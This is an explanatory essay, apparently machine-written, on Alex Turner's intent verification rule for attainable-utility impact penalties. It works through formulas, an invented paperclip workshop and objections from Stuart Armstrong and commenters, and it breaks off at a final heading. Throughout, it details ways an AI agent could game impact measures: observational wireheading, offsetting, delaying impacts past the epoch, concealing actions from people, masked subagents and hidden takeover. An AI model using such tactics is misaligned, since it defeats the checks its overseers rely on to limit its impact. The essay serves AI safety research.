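# Intent verification as a limit on AI impact: how it could be relaxed, and what could replace it

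## Impact penalties and the ways an agent can game them

An impact penalty lowers an AI agent's score according to how much its actions change something, such as the state of the world or what the agent and others can still achieve in it. Nobody knows how to write down everything people care about, so an agent will work from an incomplete goal, and the penalty is meant to stop it from wrecking what the goal leaves out. But the penalty also rewards the agent for any trick that makes its impact look small. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner (2018) proposed a remedy he called intent verification, which forbids an action unless it makes the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Turner conceded that the rule might be too strict. How far it can be relaxed depends on which tricks it has to stop, and those depend on how the penalty works.

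### Side effects of an incomplete goal

A side effect is a change an agent causes that is not part of its stated goal. The usual example is a robot that is told to cross a room and breaks a vase in its way. The robot earns points for reaching the far side and loses none for breaking the vase, so if it maximises its points, it will break the vase whenever this saves a step. A designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would have to do the same for the carpet, the cat and everything else the instruction left unstated.

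Agents built on large language models cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and compared every change the agent made with the changes the user had authorised. In 15.2% of runs, the agent changed something it had no permission to change. For example, an agent asked to answer a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket. More than half of these breaches came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of the runs that reached the goal still contained an unauthorised change, which is probably the fairer figure. Both figures include unauthorised changes that did no damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) studies damage, and uses the term "harmful success" for when a coding agent finishes a harmless task but deletes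 unrelated files or weakens access controls along the way. The user may not notice the damage because the task was completed.

These agents mostly misjudge the scope of a request. An agent that maximises a fixed score very capably raises a different worry, which Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to make precise in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent's objective scores only outcomes and merely approximates what the designer wants. Under conditions they specify, a sufficiently capable agent of this kind does worse by the designer's standards than a policy chosen in complete ignorance. The ignorant policy is useless but harmless, because serious damage takes competence. In their example of a coding agent for an energy grid, an agent that does nothing leaves the utility company with the grid as people run it now. Preventing the bad result by specifying the objective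 better would require an impractically large amount of information from the designer. Marklund and colleagues would instead limit the agent's capability, whereas an impact penalty leaves the capability in place and lowers the agent's score for some uses of it.

### What the penalty compares

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the general form as

$$U = u - \mu R$$

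Here u is the agent's goal, R measures its impact, and μ sets the weight of impact relative to the goal. They want u to have an upper bound that the agent can approach without too much difficulty, and R to have no upper bound. Otherwise the agent could accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous gain in u.

Choosing R is the hard part, because impact is a difference and the designer has to decide what to compare the agent's conduct with. Turner uses the null action, ∅, which is designated as doing nothing, but not every environment has one. On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of an agent that moves down a branching tree and closes off some options at each step, whatever it does.

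Even when a null action is available, an agent can game a penalty that grows with the distance between the actual world and the world in which it had never acted. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) points out that such an agent might rescue a vase, collect the reward, and then dispose of the vase anyway. Daniel Filan, the interviewer on AXRP, described an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed, to keep the world the same. Both agents are offsetting, which means acting to cancel a measured impact in order to avoid the penalty. They do it ex post, after the impact has occurred. Part of the solution is to change the baseline, which is the state or course of events with which the actual one is compared.

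### Attainable utility and the 2018 formula

Turner also changed what the penalty measures. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes the agent for changes in how well it could achieve various goals, regardless of what changes physically.

Take an agent with a history h of past actions and observations and a model p that predicts what it will observe next. A goal is a utility function u that gives any history a score between 0 and 1. The attainable utility of u after an action a_t is the expected score the agent would get if it pursued u as well as possible from there:

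$$Q_u(h,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{o_t}\Bigl[\max_{a_{t+1}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+1}}\bigl[\cdots\max_{a_{t+m}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+m}}[\,u(a_t o_t\ldots a_{t+m}o_{t+m})\,]\cdots\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Read from the left, the formula has the agent take action a_t and see an observation o_t. The agent then picks the best next action given what it saw, and so on for m further steps. Then u scores the whole sequence. Each 𝔼 is an average over the possible next observations, weighted by their probabilities under p. Turner compares plain utility to the dollars a person has, and attainable utility to the additional dollars the person could get within a year by acting optimally. Once the agent is switched off, its attainable utility is 0 for every goal.

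The penalty for an action adds up the changes in attainable utility over a set of goals:

$$\text{Penalty}(a)=\sum_{u}2^{-\ell(u)}\,\Bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_u(h_{\text{inaction}})\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_u(h_{\text{action}})\bigr]\Bigr|$$

In the idealised version, the set contains every computable utility function, and the weight shrinks as the description length ℓ(u) grows, so simple goals count most. A real designer would have to pick a few functions. The two histories inside the bars are the same up to the action in question. In one, the agent takes the action and then waits for the rest of the plan; in the other, it starts waiting immediately. If the plan is to open a door, walk across the room and sit down, the penalty for walking compares opening the door and then waiting with opening the door, walking across and then waiting. Turner also suggests a second calculation, which measures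 attainable utility immediately after the action instead of at the end of the plan. The penalty is the larger of the two results. This catches effects that fade while the agent waits, such as a temporary improvement to itself.

Because of the absolute value bars, the penalty counts gains in ability as much as losses. It penalizes an agent for pouring its resources into one goal, which makes it less able to reach others, and for acquiring resources or skills, which makes it more able to reach almost all of them. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of work on the subject, lists as an added benefit that such an agent has no incentive to amass power or improve itself. The bars also prevent ex post offsetting. Each action has its own non-negative penalty, so a later action, such as smashing the rescued vase, can add to the total but never reduce it.

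A raw penalty means little without a scale. Turner imagines a device that, on a signal, spends a tiny amount of energy to make one paperclip. The penalty for sending the signal is the ImpactUnit. The agent re-estimates it at every step and keeps the smallest non-zero value found so far. The designer then allows a budget of N such units, and the agent maximises

$$u'_A = u_A-\sum_{k}\frac{\text{Penalty}(a_k)}{N\cdot\text{ImpactUnit}}$$

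where u_A is the goal the agent was given. The agent plans over an epoch, a fixed period that Turner puts at a hundred years by way of example. Charges from earlier actions stay on its account until the epoch ends, unless the rest of the plan is nothing but waiting.

Turner would start with a small N and raise it slowly until the agent becomes useful. On AXRP he was more pessimistic about this control, because he expected competition to make firms raise N too far even if the measure itself worked.

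Since u_A lies between 0 and 1, any scaled charge above 1 effectively bans an action. A plan containing an action with a charge of 1.01 can score at most 1 − 1.01 = −0.01, whereas waiting scores at least 0. Turner applies this charge to any action that the agent expects to raise the ImpactUnit, which would loosen the budget, and to every action except ∅ if the ImpactUnit is zero.

### The paint example

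Turner works through a grid small enough to check by hand. An agent stands between a bucket of paint and a closet with a one-way door. It can wait, enter the closet, or knock over the bucket, which paints a square of floor. Its goal, u_A, is for the square to be painted. The penalty covers four goals, each weighted 1/4, that score 1 if their condition holds and 0 if not. N is 1 and the ImpactUnit is 0.5.

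| | Wait (∅) | Paint | Enter closet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable: square painted | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attainable: square not painted | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attainable: agent in closet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Attainable: agent not in closet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Penalty | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Penalty ÷ (N × ImpactUnit) | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| u_A minus scaled penalty | 0 | 1/2 | −1 |

The first column is all ones because an agent that waits can still do any of these things later. Painting removes one option, the unpainted floor. Entering the closet removes two, since the agent can neither come out nor reach the bucket, and the agent gains nothing by it. So the agent paints the square and then stops. This result depends on the scale. With an ImpactUnit of 0.2, the penalty for painting would be 1.25, and the agent would not paint.

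### Ways to game the penalty

Turner proves that no action can change attainable u_A without changing the attainable utility of at least one other goal. So if the set contains every computable goal, every useful action incurs some penalty. But the theorem sets no lower limit on the size of the change, and a clever agent only needs to keep it small. People had already pointed out several tactics for doing so by the time Turner published.

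Observational wireheading is possible because these utility functions score actions and observations. The agent builds a device that detects which goal it is currently pursuing and displays observations to suit that goal. The penalty calculation measures how well the agent could pursue other goals with the device in place. The device can keep each of those measurements at the level it would have had if the agent had waited, so the agent can maximise u_A freely.

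In ex ante offsetting, the agent cancels an impact before it occurs. Suppose a plan scores highly on u_A, but the agent predicts that people will react to it in a way that changes a great deal. The agent can carry out the plan and incur the full penalty, or it can first set off a chain of events that reduces the later penalty. The argument against ex post offsetting does not rule this out, because it only shows that an agent cannot reverse penalties it has already incurred. In ex ante offsetting, the agent prevents the large penalty from being incurred at all.

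In impact shunting, the agent uses some mechanism to delay the impact until the epoch is over, or until after the last step that the attainable utility calculation covers. A hundred-year epoch makes this harder but doesn't rule it out, and shunting gets easier towards the end of the epoch, when a short delay is enough.

Turner's last entry covers clinginess and concealment. Clinginess, or interference, means keeping measured impact low by stopping other people or processes from changing the world. Concealment means hiding what the agent is doing so that nobody reacts. Both reduce the part of the agent's impact that would have come through human responses, which can be large. If an action makes people more likely to switch the agent off, all its attainable utilities fall towards 0 and the penalty rises. Turner counted on this to make the agent wary of anything people would disapprove of, but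 he also saw that it would still do small bad things if it were "practically sure we won't find out". The incentives to behave well and to hide are hard to separate because the same penalty creates both.

Turner thought there were probably more such tactics. He suspected that every such tactic, when broken down into small enough actions, includes at least one that lowers the penalty without advancing u_A. Intent verification depends on this conjecture, which is drawn from a short list of examples.

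### A workshop with five cases

This section compares the proposals using an invented workshop example, which does not appear in any of the works discussed here. An agent runs a machine that makes paperclips, and ten steps of the epoch remain. At each step the agent can make a clip, wait, or do something else. Each clip adds 0.05 to u_A, and nothing else counts towards it. If the agent makes a clip now, it can make nine more, so attainable u_A over the rest of the epoch is 10 × 0.05 = 0.50. If it waits, it has nine steps left to make clips, so attainable u_A is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45.

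1. *The vase.* The agent makes a clip in a way that also breaks a vase. Attainable u_A is 0.50, exactly as for a careful make step, because the vase has no place in u_A. This is a plain side effect, and a good rule would prevent it.

2. *The oil.* Oil has spilled on the floor, where it does not slow production. The agent spends a step wiping it up. That step yields no clip, so attainable u_A is 0.45, the same as for waiting. Most owners of a workshop would be glad of the help.

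3. *The reaction.* A person will later respond to the agent's work by changing a good deal in the workshop, though not the output of clips. The agent spends a step making sure that this response never happens. Attainable u_A is again 0.45. Here the agent is offsetting ex ante at the person's expense, and a good rule would forbid it.

4. *The subagent.* The agent builds a subagent, a second machine that acts on its behalf, and arranges matters so that its own measured abilities hardly differ from what they would be after waiting. The measured penalty stays near zero whatever the subagent goes on to do. This case has no single figure for attainable u_A, which depends on how much the subagent adds to production.

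5. *The second machine.* In this variant the agent can spend one step buying a second clip machine, which doubles output from the next step on. If it buys now, nine steps at 0.10 give 0.90. If it makes a clip now and buys at the next step, it gets 0.05 and then eight steps at 0.10, or 0.85. If it waits and then buys, it gets 0.80. The purchase is the best thing the agent can do for its goal, and it also leaves the agent with more productive capacity than the owner may have meant it to have.

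## What intent verification requires of each action

An agent that pursues only u_A has no reason to take a step that brings u_A no closer, but an agent that pursues u_A under an impact penalty may take such a step to lower the penalty. So if an action does nothing for u_A, the agent is probably taking it because of the penalty. Intent verification checks for such actions by comparing two estimates of attainable utility, rather than by looking for an intention inside the agent. The agent already has to calculate attainable utility for AUP.

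### The argument for the test

Turner's argument in *Towards a New Impact Measure* takes up only a few informal sentences. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. An agent pursuing u_A acts only when, according to its own model, acting makes u_A more attainable than waiting would.
2. This is true of every action in its plan, however finely one divides the plan into actions.
3. A plan that games the impact penalty contains at least one action that does not make u_A more attainable than waiting would.
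4. Therefore a rule that forbids such actions stops the gaming and leaves honest plans alone.

An agent pursuing a goal acts only when acting helps, almost by definition, although an agent that is indifferent between acting and waiting might do either. The claim that every small step of an honest plan helps is stronger, since many useful steps produce results only later. The test allows for this by measuring what becomes attainable, so a preparatory step can pass before it has produced anything. Turner conjectured that gaming always involves a useless step, and if this is false, the test lets some gaming through. The test is too strict if honest plans sometimes need a step that doesn't help, which Turner considered the lesser fault.

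His claims that AUP prevents ex ante offsetting and largely avoids clinginess both depend on the test. He also thought it was the most likely way to reach a formal argument that AUP resists the standard ways of gaming an impact measure.

### Attainable u_A up to the end of the epoch

The attainable utility in the penalty formula looks a fixed number of steps ahead. For the test, Turner uses a version that looks ahead to T, the last step of the current epoch:

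$$Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u}(h,a_t)=\mathbb{E}_{o_t}\Bigl[\max_{a_{t+1}}\mathbb{E}_{o_{t+1}}\bigl[\cdots\max_{a_T}\mathbb{E}_{o_T}[\,u(h\,a_t o_t\ldots a_T o_T)\,]\cdots\bigr]\Bigr]$$

The formula is the same as before, except that u now scores the whole history, including what the agent did before a_t. This makes little difference in the workshop. If the agent has already made two clips, attainable u_A is 0.60 after making another and 0.55 after waiting, so the gap is still 0.05. The change matters more for a goal that the agent can complete. Suppose u_A is 1 once five clips exist and 0 until then. After the fifth clip, attainable u_A is 1 whatever the agent does, so no action can improve on waiting and the agent has to stop. If the score ignored the past, the agent would start making five more.

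The formula assumes that after a_t the agent is free to do whatever is best for u_A, including things the impact penalty would deter. Attainable u_A is therefore what an unrestrained agent could get, which may be far more than the penalised agent will try to get. The formula also assumes that if the agent waits now, it can still act at the next step. In the workshop, waiting means making one fewer clip, because each step can yield only one. If the agent could put the job off without losing a clip, starting now would only tie with waiting.

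### The granular form

The granular form of the test assumes that the agent's actions are very small. It adds this charge to the ordinary scaled penalty for an action a:

$$\text{charge}(a)=\begin{cases}1.01 & \text{if } a\neq\varnothing \text{ and } Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,a)\le Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,\varnothing)\\[4pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Any action other than the null action ∅ has to make attainable u_A strictly higher than it would be after ∅, by any amount. The action doesn't have to be the best one available, because the test compares it only with ∅. The agent makes this comparison for the moment right after the action, not for the end of the plan. An action that fails gets a penalty of 1.01, which Turner uses elsewhere to ban an action outright.

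On Turner's account, each tactic on his list includes a step that fails the test. Building a device that feeds the agent tailored observations takes steps that do nothing for u_A, and so does installing a mechanism that delays an impact until the epoch is over. Turner also mentions an exotic kind of self-improvement that works only while the agent is maximising its penalised score. Both the immediate and the long-term penalty could miss it, because they measure how well the agent would do if it pursued other goals. It still fails the test, which measures how well the agent would do if it pursued plain u_A, because the improvement doesn't help with that either.

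A commenter on Turner's post proposed a subtler way around the penalty. Suppose an agent could seize control of its surroundings after 100 steps of work, which would help it with almost any goal. Each step of work would normally incur a penalty because it brings control closer. So the agent first builds a device that delays it by one step for every step it works. Working now leaves 99 steps of work and one of delay, while waiting leaves 100 steps of work. Control is 100 steps away either way, so working changes no attainable utility and the penalty is zero. But Turner realised that all 100 steps would incur the 1.01 charge, because the device makes working no better than waiting for any goal, including u_A. To get past both the penalty and the test, the agent needs a step that helps u_A while barely changing its measured ability to reach other goals.

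### The coarse form

Some agents choose between large actions, such as Turner's example of going to the store and buying food. A large action can combine useful steps with useless ones. Suppose the workshop agent has a single three-step action that makes a clip, prevents the person's response, and makes another clip. The agent can then make seven more clips in the seven remaining steps, for a total of nine and an attainable u_A of 0.45. If it waited for those first three steps instead, it could make only seven clips, for 0.35. The large action therefore beats waiting and passes the granular comparison. If the agent had taken the steps one by one, the middle one would have tied with waiting and incurred the charge.

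For this situation, Turner suggested a different rule. The agent may choose only between ∅ and the action that is best for u_A:

$$a_t\in\Bigl\{\varnothing,\ \arg\max_{a}Q^{\text{epoch}}_{u_A}(h,a)\Bigr\}$$

The agent then follows the best plan for its goal until the impact penalty for the next action is too high, at which point it does nothing. The rule excludes the combined action because the agent could have spent the three steps making three clips, for an attainable u_A of 0.50. Turner also mentioned that the rule might allow actions that are nearly the best.

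### The workshop under both forms

| Step | Attainable u_A | Granular form | Coarse form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait (∅) | 0.45 | allows | allows |
| Make a clip carefully | 0.50 | allows | allows |
| Make a clip and break the vase | 0.50 | allows | allows |
| Wipe up the oil | 0.45 | forbids | forbids |
| Prevent the person's reaction | 0.45 | forbids | forbids |
| *With a second machine for sale:* wait | 0.80 | allows | allows |
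| Make a clip | 0.85 | allows | forbids |
| Buy the machine | 0.90 | allows | allows |

Breaking the vase passes the intent verification test. Since the careful step does no better for u_A than breaking it, the test gives the agent no reason to prefer the careful step. Only an impact penalty can do that, so the test can't replace the penalty, and Turner never meant it to. He expected the penalty to deal with the large effects that an ordinary u_A-maximiser would cause, and the test to deal with the odd things that such a maximiser would never do. He left open whether some bad behaviour gets past both.

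The coarse form allows both the vase-breaking step and the careful one only because they are tied for best. If the careful method were even slightly slower, the coarse form would exclude it, leaving the agent to choose between breaking the vase and waiting.

Wiping up the oil and preventing the reaction each score the same as waiting under u_A, so both forms of the test forbid them. The test can't distinguish the helpful act from the offsetting one, because u_A doesn't depend on whether the floor is clean or on what the person does.

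The two forms give different results for the second machine. The granular form allows the agent either to buy it or to make a clip with the existing machine, and the impact penalty determines which the agent prefers. The coarse form allows the agent only to buy or wait. Suppose the scaled penalty for the purchase is 0.95 whenever the agent makes it. Buying at once could bring at most 0.90 − 0.95 = −0.05, so the agent waits. At each later step, buying is still the best action for u_A but the penalty still outweighs the gain, so the agent keeps waiting until two steps remain. Making two clips is then worth as much as buying a machine and using it once, so the agent can make two clips, for a u_A of 0.10 before any penalty on them. Under the granular form it could have made ten, for 0.50. The coarse form thus prevents the agent from using the existing machine throughout, which most owners would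 have wanted, and relies entirely on the impact penalty to stop the purchase.

### Armstrong's subagent

Stuart Armstrong, one of the two authors of *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, answered Turner's proposal in 2018 with a case in which the agent releases a powerful subagent and pays no more than it would for a harmless action. It is a version of observational wireheading, and Armstrong worked out in detail why the penalty misses it. The argument goes as follows:

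1. Besides ∅, the agent has an action a_null, which has exactly the same effects as ∅. It also has an action a_sub, which has the same effects as ∅ on every turn but the first. If the agent takes a_sub on the first turn, it creates a subagent.

2. The subagent controls what the agent observes. It makes sure that all later observations are exactly as probable as they would have been after ∅ or a_null. In every other respect it maximises u_A.

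3. Define a swap σ on histories. If the first action is a_sub, σ replaces it with a_null, and if it is a_null, σ replaces it with a_sub. Everything else stays the same, so applying σ twice restores the original history.

4. Every utility function u then has a partner σ(u), which gives a history the score that u would give to the swapped history. The idealised AUP penalty covers every computable utility function, so it covers both partners. It takes about as many symbols to describe one as the other, so both have about the same weight.

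5. The observations are equally probable after either first action. The attainable utility of σ(u) along a swapped history therefore equals the attainable utility of u along the original one:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{\sigma(u)}(\sigma(h))\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_{u}(\sigma(\sigma(h)))\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Q_u(h)\bigr]$$

6. Each term in the penalty for a_sub therefore has a matching term, of about the same size, in the penalty for a_null. The two totals are about the same:

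$$\text{Penalty}(a_{\text{sub}})\approx\text{Penalty}(a_{\text{null}})$$

The same matching holds for the penalties on everything the agent does afterwards.

The penalty counts a_sub's effect on u_A, but it also counts a matching effect for a_null. Armstrong lets u_A be the agent's best guess at the number of paperclips in the world. The agent knows what it has released, so a_sub raises attainable u_A enormously. The partner of u_A is a strange goal that scores the harmless action as if it had released the subagent, so a_null raises the attainability of that goal by just as much. Because the set contains every computable goal, the penalty weighs the strange goal about as heavily as u_A.

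The equality is only approximate. Describing the partner takes an extra instruction to swap the two actions, and since weights fall exponentially with description length, this could change the weights by a fixed factor. But that factor depends on the length of the instruction, not on what the subagent does, so the penalty still wouldn't grow with the damage.

Armstrong acknowledged a "slight cheat" in the set-up. Formally, the utility functions score actions and observations, but his subagent changes the world beyond what the agent observes. A penalty that covered only goals that track large changes in the world would catch the subagent, but the designer would have to choose those goals. Armstrong's earlier "twenty billion questions" proposal similarly relies on a very thorough selection of variables to monitor, and Turner had wanted a measure that needs no such list. Picking a handful of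 goals that score observations alone would not help either, because the subagent keeps the observations the same and the penalty on those goals would be zero.

### Turner's answer

Turner replied that intent verification rules the plan out in both forms. In the granular form, this depends on breaking a_sub into smaller actions. As a single action, a_sub would pass, since it makes u_A far more attainable than waiting does. But Turner argued that an agent would need many small actions to set up such a device, and that many of them would not make u_A more attainable.

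In the workshop's subagent case, suppose the agent needs two steps to build a second machine that makes one clip per step on its own, and a third step to fit it with a mask that keeps the agent's measured abilities where they would have been after waiting. With ten steps left, the agent can spend two on building and then run both machines for eight, making 16 clips for an attainable u_A of 0.80. If it waits a step before building, both machines can run for only seven steps, for 0.70. Both building steps therefore pass by the same margin. If the agent spends the third step fitting the mask, the second machine makes eight clips and the agent seven, for 0.75. Waiting at that step also gives 0.75, so fitting the mask incurs the 1.01 charge, and the agent won't follow any plan that includes it. The agent may still build the machine without the mask, and then the impact penalty can measure what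 the machine adds to its abilities.

Suppose the coarse form treats building the machine and fitting the mask as a single three-step action, worth 0.75. The agent could instead use the three steps to build the machine and make a clip, which is worth 0.80. The coarse form excludes the masked version because it is not the best action for u_A. Turner compared a hidden takeover of the world with an open one. Hiding the takeover wastes resources, so the hidden takeover fails the test. The open takeover passes, but its ordinary impact penalty is prohibitive.

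This second answer works only if the agent has a plainer way to get a subagent, which Armstrong's abstract set-up doesn't guarantee. If a_sub were the only way, it could well be the best action for u_A. The coarse form would then allow it, and the impact penalty would miss it for the reasons Armstrong gave. Turner thought it made little sense to work with actions this coarse, so his argument rests mainly on the granular form and on the conjecture that hiding an impact always requires a separate step. Armstrong replied that if actions were divided finely enough, an honest low-impact plan would fail the test as well.

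## Objections: what intent verification wrongly forbids and wrongly permits

After Turner's proposal, some readers argued that intent verification forbids ordinary steps of an honest plan, and others that a harmful step can pass it. Turner was less worried about the rule being too strict, because he thought a designer could loosen it. But loosening helps only if the rule already distinguishes honest steps from gaming, and according to several of the objections, it does not.

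### Waiting until the last moment

Turner's argument starts from the claim that an agent pursuing a goal acts only when acting is better than waiting. The claim fails whenever the agent could do the job just as well later. One reader asked whether, in a deterministic world that the agent understands, the test would make the agent wait until the last step at which it could still complete its plan. Turner doubted this at first, then agreed.

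Suppose the workshop's owner wants only three clips, so u_A is the number of clips made, up to three, divided by three. The entries under the first three actions are attainable u_A.

| Steps left | Make a clip | Wait (∅) | Prevent the person's reaction | Granular form allows | Coarse form allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | waiting | all three |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | waiting | all three |
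| 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 | waiting, making a clip | waiting, making a clip |

With ten steps left, the agent can still make all three clips if it waits, so making one now ties with waiting and gets the 1.01 penalty. The tie lasts until three steps remain, so if the epoch is a hundred years, the owner gets the clips at the very end.

The coarse form avoids the delay because making a clip is tied for best from the start. But preventing the person's reaction is also tied for best. In the original workshop, the coarse form excluded that step only because taking it meant making one fewer clip. Here the agent has seven steps to spare and can prevent the reaction without losing a clip, so the coarse form permits the offsetting that Turner designed it to stop.

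Turner did not expect such worlds to be common, and he thought an agent that wrongly believed it had time to spare would start acting once it discovered its mistake. He is right that a little uncertainty breaks the tie. If each attempt to make a clip fails one time in ten, then with ten steps left, trying now raises attainable u_A by about 0.0000009, and the granular form accepts any increase. But an agent would need extremely precise estimates to tell that gain from zero. It can also discover its mistake too late. If the agent is certain that the machine never jams, it waits until three steps are left, and if the machine then jams once, the owner loses a clip.

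The paint example in *Towards a New Impact Measure* fails for the same reason. Attainable u_A is 1 whether the agent paints or waits, because an agent that waits can still paint later. Turner's calculation gives painting a score of 1/2 but omits the intent verification penalty. Including it lowers the score to 1/2 − 1.01 = −0.51, so the agent waits. Painting beats waiting, by 1 to 0, only on the last step of the epoch.

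The impact penalty can cause delay even without intent verification. In one of the small grid worlds where Turner tested AUP, the agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog. The penalty for each step depends on what would happen if the agent then stopped, and stopping in the dog's path has a large effect. So the agent waited until near the end of its plan, when little time remained over which the effects of stopping would be counted. Breaking ties in favour of acting would therefore not remove all of the delay.

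### Preparation that an unrestrained agent would abandon

In the workshop, making a clip passes the test easily because it takes only one step. The reader who had proposed the delaying device asked what happens when a clip takes five steps. Attainable u_A is what an unrestrained agent could get. If that agent's best plan is to seize control of its surroundings, it will abandon the half-made clip to do so. Starting the clip then gains nothing over waiting, so the test forbids it.

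A small change to the workshop produces this result. Suppose a clip takes two steps, cutting the wire and bending it. The agent can also use one step to buy a new machine that adds 0.10 to u_A for every step the agent runs it. Ten steps remain.

- If the agent cuts the wire, its best continuation is to abandon the wire, buy the machine and run it for eight steps, for 0.80.
- If the agent waits, its best continuation is to buy the machine and run it for eight steps, also for 0.80.

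Cutting the wire scores the same as waiting, so the granular form forbids it. Buying the machine at once is worth 0.90 and passes, but suppose the impact penalty rules it out, as it did before. Then the agent waits until two steps remain, when it is too late to profit from the machine, and makes one clip. It could have made five if no machine had been for sale. Nearly all of the agent's honest work fails the test because a plan it will never carry out is available.

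Turner replied that catching too many honest actions is a good problem to have, because stopping malignant ones is harder and a designer can then loosen the test. The reader compared this to a filter that accepts actions at random, which blocks every bad action at its strictest setting but never becomes useful when loosened. Turner called the comparison a straw man, but the reader had meant it only to show that Turner's reply gave no reason to think loosening the test would let in good actions before bad ones.

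Another participant agreed that even if a measure blocked all malignant behaviour, the whole difficulty of making it lenient enough could remain. Turner thought that an agent under the test could apparently do every task in at least one way, and that designers should look for more ways. The two-step clip example suggests that having one way may not be very useful, because the agent can make one clip but not a second.

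### The coffee and the baby

Turner's test also assumes that every step of an honest plan helps, however finely the plan is divided. Armstrong disagreed. He compared three policies for pursuing u_A: one without restriction, one that honestly tries to keep the impact low, and one with a subagent that hides the impact. He argued that any policy other than the best one for u_A breaks down roughly into parts that raise u_A and parts that lower it. If the goal is to make coffee, for example, taking care not to crush a baby on the way lowers u_A. With fine enough actions, the honest policy therefore contains steps that lower u_A, and the test can't distinguish it from the policy with the subagent.

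Turner answered that many suboptimal actions are still better than doing nothing. For example, making one paperclip is better than making none, and an agent that doesn't avoid the baby might be shut off. He expected there to be gentle plans in which every step helps, but he considered how far this holds an open question.

Suppose an agent on a grid can reach the coffee in three steps by going straight over the baby, or in five by a detour that begins with a step to the side. u_A is 1 minus 0.1 for each step until the coffee is ready. If the agent waits once and then goes straight, it needs four steps, so u_A is 0.6. If it steps to the side, it needs five, so u_A is 0.5. The test forbids the sidestep because it is worse for u_A than waiting. The other four steps of the detour would pass, but the agent can't reach them without the sidestep.

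This holds for any such route, because a step beats waiting only if it shortens the remaining distance, measured along the shortest path even if that path goes over babies. A route made only of such steps is a shortest path, so every longer route contains at least one step that doesn't beat waiting. Armstrong's claim is therefore right for problems of this kind. An impact penalty may still stop the agent from crushing the baby, but then the agent makes no coffee.

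Turner's paperclip example works because the agent shows restraint by making one clip and then waiting, which the test always allows. Avoiding the baby requires a different action, and the test compares that action with what a careless agent could do after waiting. Armstrong's next example falls between the two. A machine asks how many clips to make, the agent enters one, and the machine asks it to confirm that it wants no more. Armstrong called confirming "clearly a suboptimal action" for making paperclips, but a suboptimal action can still pass the test. Confirming passes if the agent can place another order afterwards, because it brings the agent a clip that waiting does not. It fails if it closes the machine for good, because waiting would keep a larger order possible.

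Intent verification does permit the detour if crushing the baby would get the agent shut off before it reaches the coffee. The straight route is then worthless, and taking the detour now gives 0.5, compared with 0.4 for waiting first. Armstrong replied that avoiding the baby is simply optimal in that case. The test permits care when carelessness would stop the agent from achieving its goal, but a plain maximiser would be careful here too.

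### Steps that help a little

Besides rejecting honest steps, intent verification may let gaming through, because a step can serve two purposes. This is a problem for Turner's conjecture that gaming always includes a useless step. One reader argued that the test misses harmful steps that provide a tiny amount of real help, particularly when the agent has no other way to get that help.

In the earlier subagent case, a mask hides the second machine from the penalty. The test rejected fitting the mask only because doing so tied with waiting, at 0.75. If the mask also reduced friction in the second machine, adding 0.001 to u_A over the remaining steps, fitting it would be worth 0.751 and would pass the granular form of the test. The reason for fitting it would still be almost entirely to evade the penalty, but the test doesn't measure how much of an action's purpose is to increase u_A.

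The coarse form would still exclude this mask, because making a clip at that step is worth 0.80. But suppose the agent has run out of wire, while the second machine has its own supply and will make eight clips whatever the agent does. Waiting is then worth 0.40 and fitting the mask is worth 0.401, so fitting it is the best action for u_A and both forms allow it. This is the case the reader raised, where the agent has no other route to the benefit.

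Turner replied that an agent would waste effort by building such a subagent. A plain maximiser has no use for an instruction not to help too much, so adding one should fail the test. The reader answered that the same subagent could be described as doing one slightly helpful thing on top of what would have happened anyway, and that description includes no wasteful restriction. Turner thought that such actions would probably be less helpful than the most helpful one available, so some version of the test should exclude them. That supports the coarse form, except when the agent has nothing more helpful left to do.

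The granular form applies to steps rather than descriptions, so the two descriptions give different results only if they correspond to different ways of building the subagent. If the agent must first build a full maximiser and then restrict it, the restricting step fails. If it can build the restricted version directly, there may be no restricting step.

### A subagent designed to pass

Armstrong's subagent hides its effects from the penalty, but the same reader proposed one that would pass by actually limiting its effects. Suppose the agent considers building a maximiser that has no impact penalty of its own. If the agent predicts that this maximiser would have a large impact, its own penalty rules out building it. But a capable maximiser would recognise that the agent will build it only if its predicted impact is low, so it would hold back. Building it would then be a low-impact action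 for the agent and very useful for u_A, so intent verification would permit it.

Turner offered only a preliminary answer. He argued that making new agents that share one's goal helps with almost any goal, so it should carry its own penalty, and the agent might do better to do the job itself. He also hoped that the agent's wariness of being switched off might deter it from making a subagent. Both arguments rely on the impact penalty, not intent verification, to stop the subagent, though the penalty may well be enough.

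In the original post, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) claimed that creating a high-impact successor is basically as impactful as being that successor. A commenter described a case that would test this. Suppose the penalty covers three goals, A, B and R. The agent's own goal is R, which takes so long to describe that it has almost no weight in the penalty. The agent can already achieve A at will and has no influence over B. It builds a powerful helper that pursues R but switches to A whenever the agent asks. The agent's ability to achieve A and B stays the same, and the large increase in its ability to achieve R adds little to the penalty.

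Intent verification might catch this helper, because the promise to switch to A does nothing for R. If the agent needs a separate step to add the promise, that step serves R no better than waiting, so it incurs the penalty. If a ready-made design already includes the promise, every step of obtaining the helper serves R and passes.

### Hiding from the off switch

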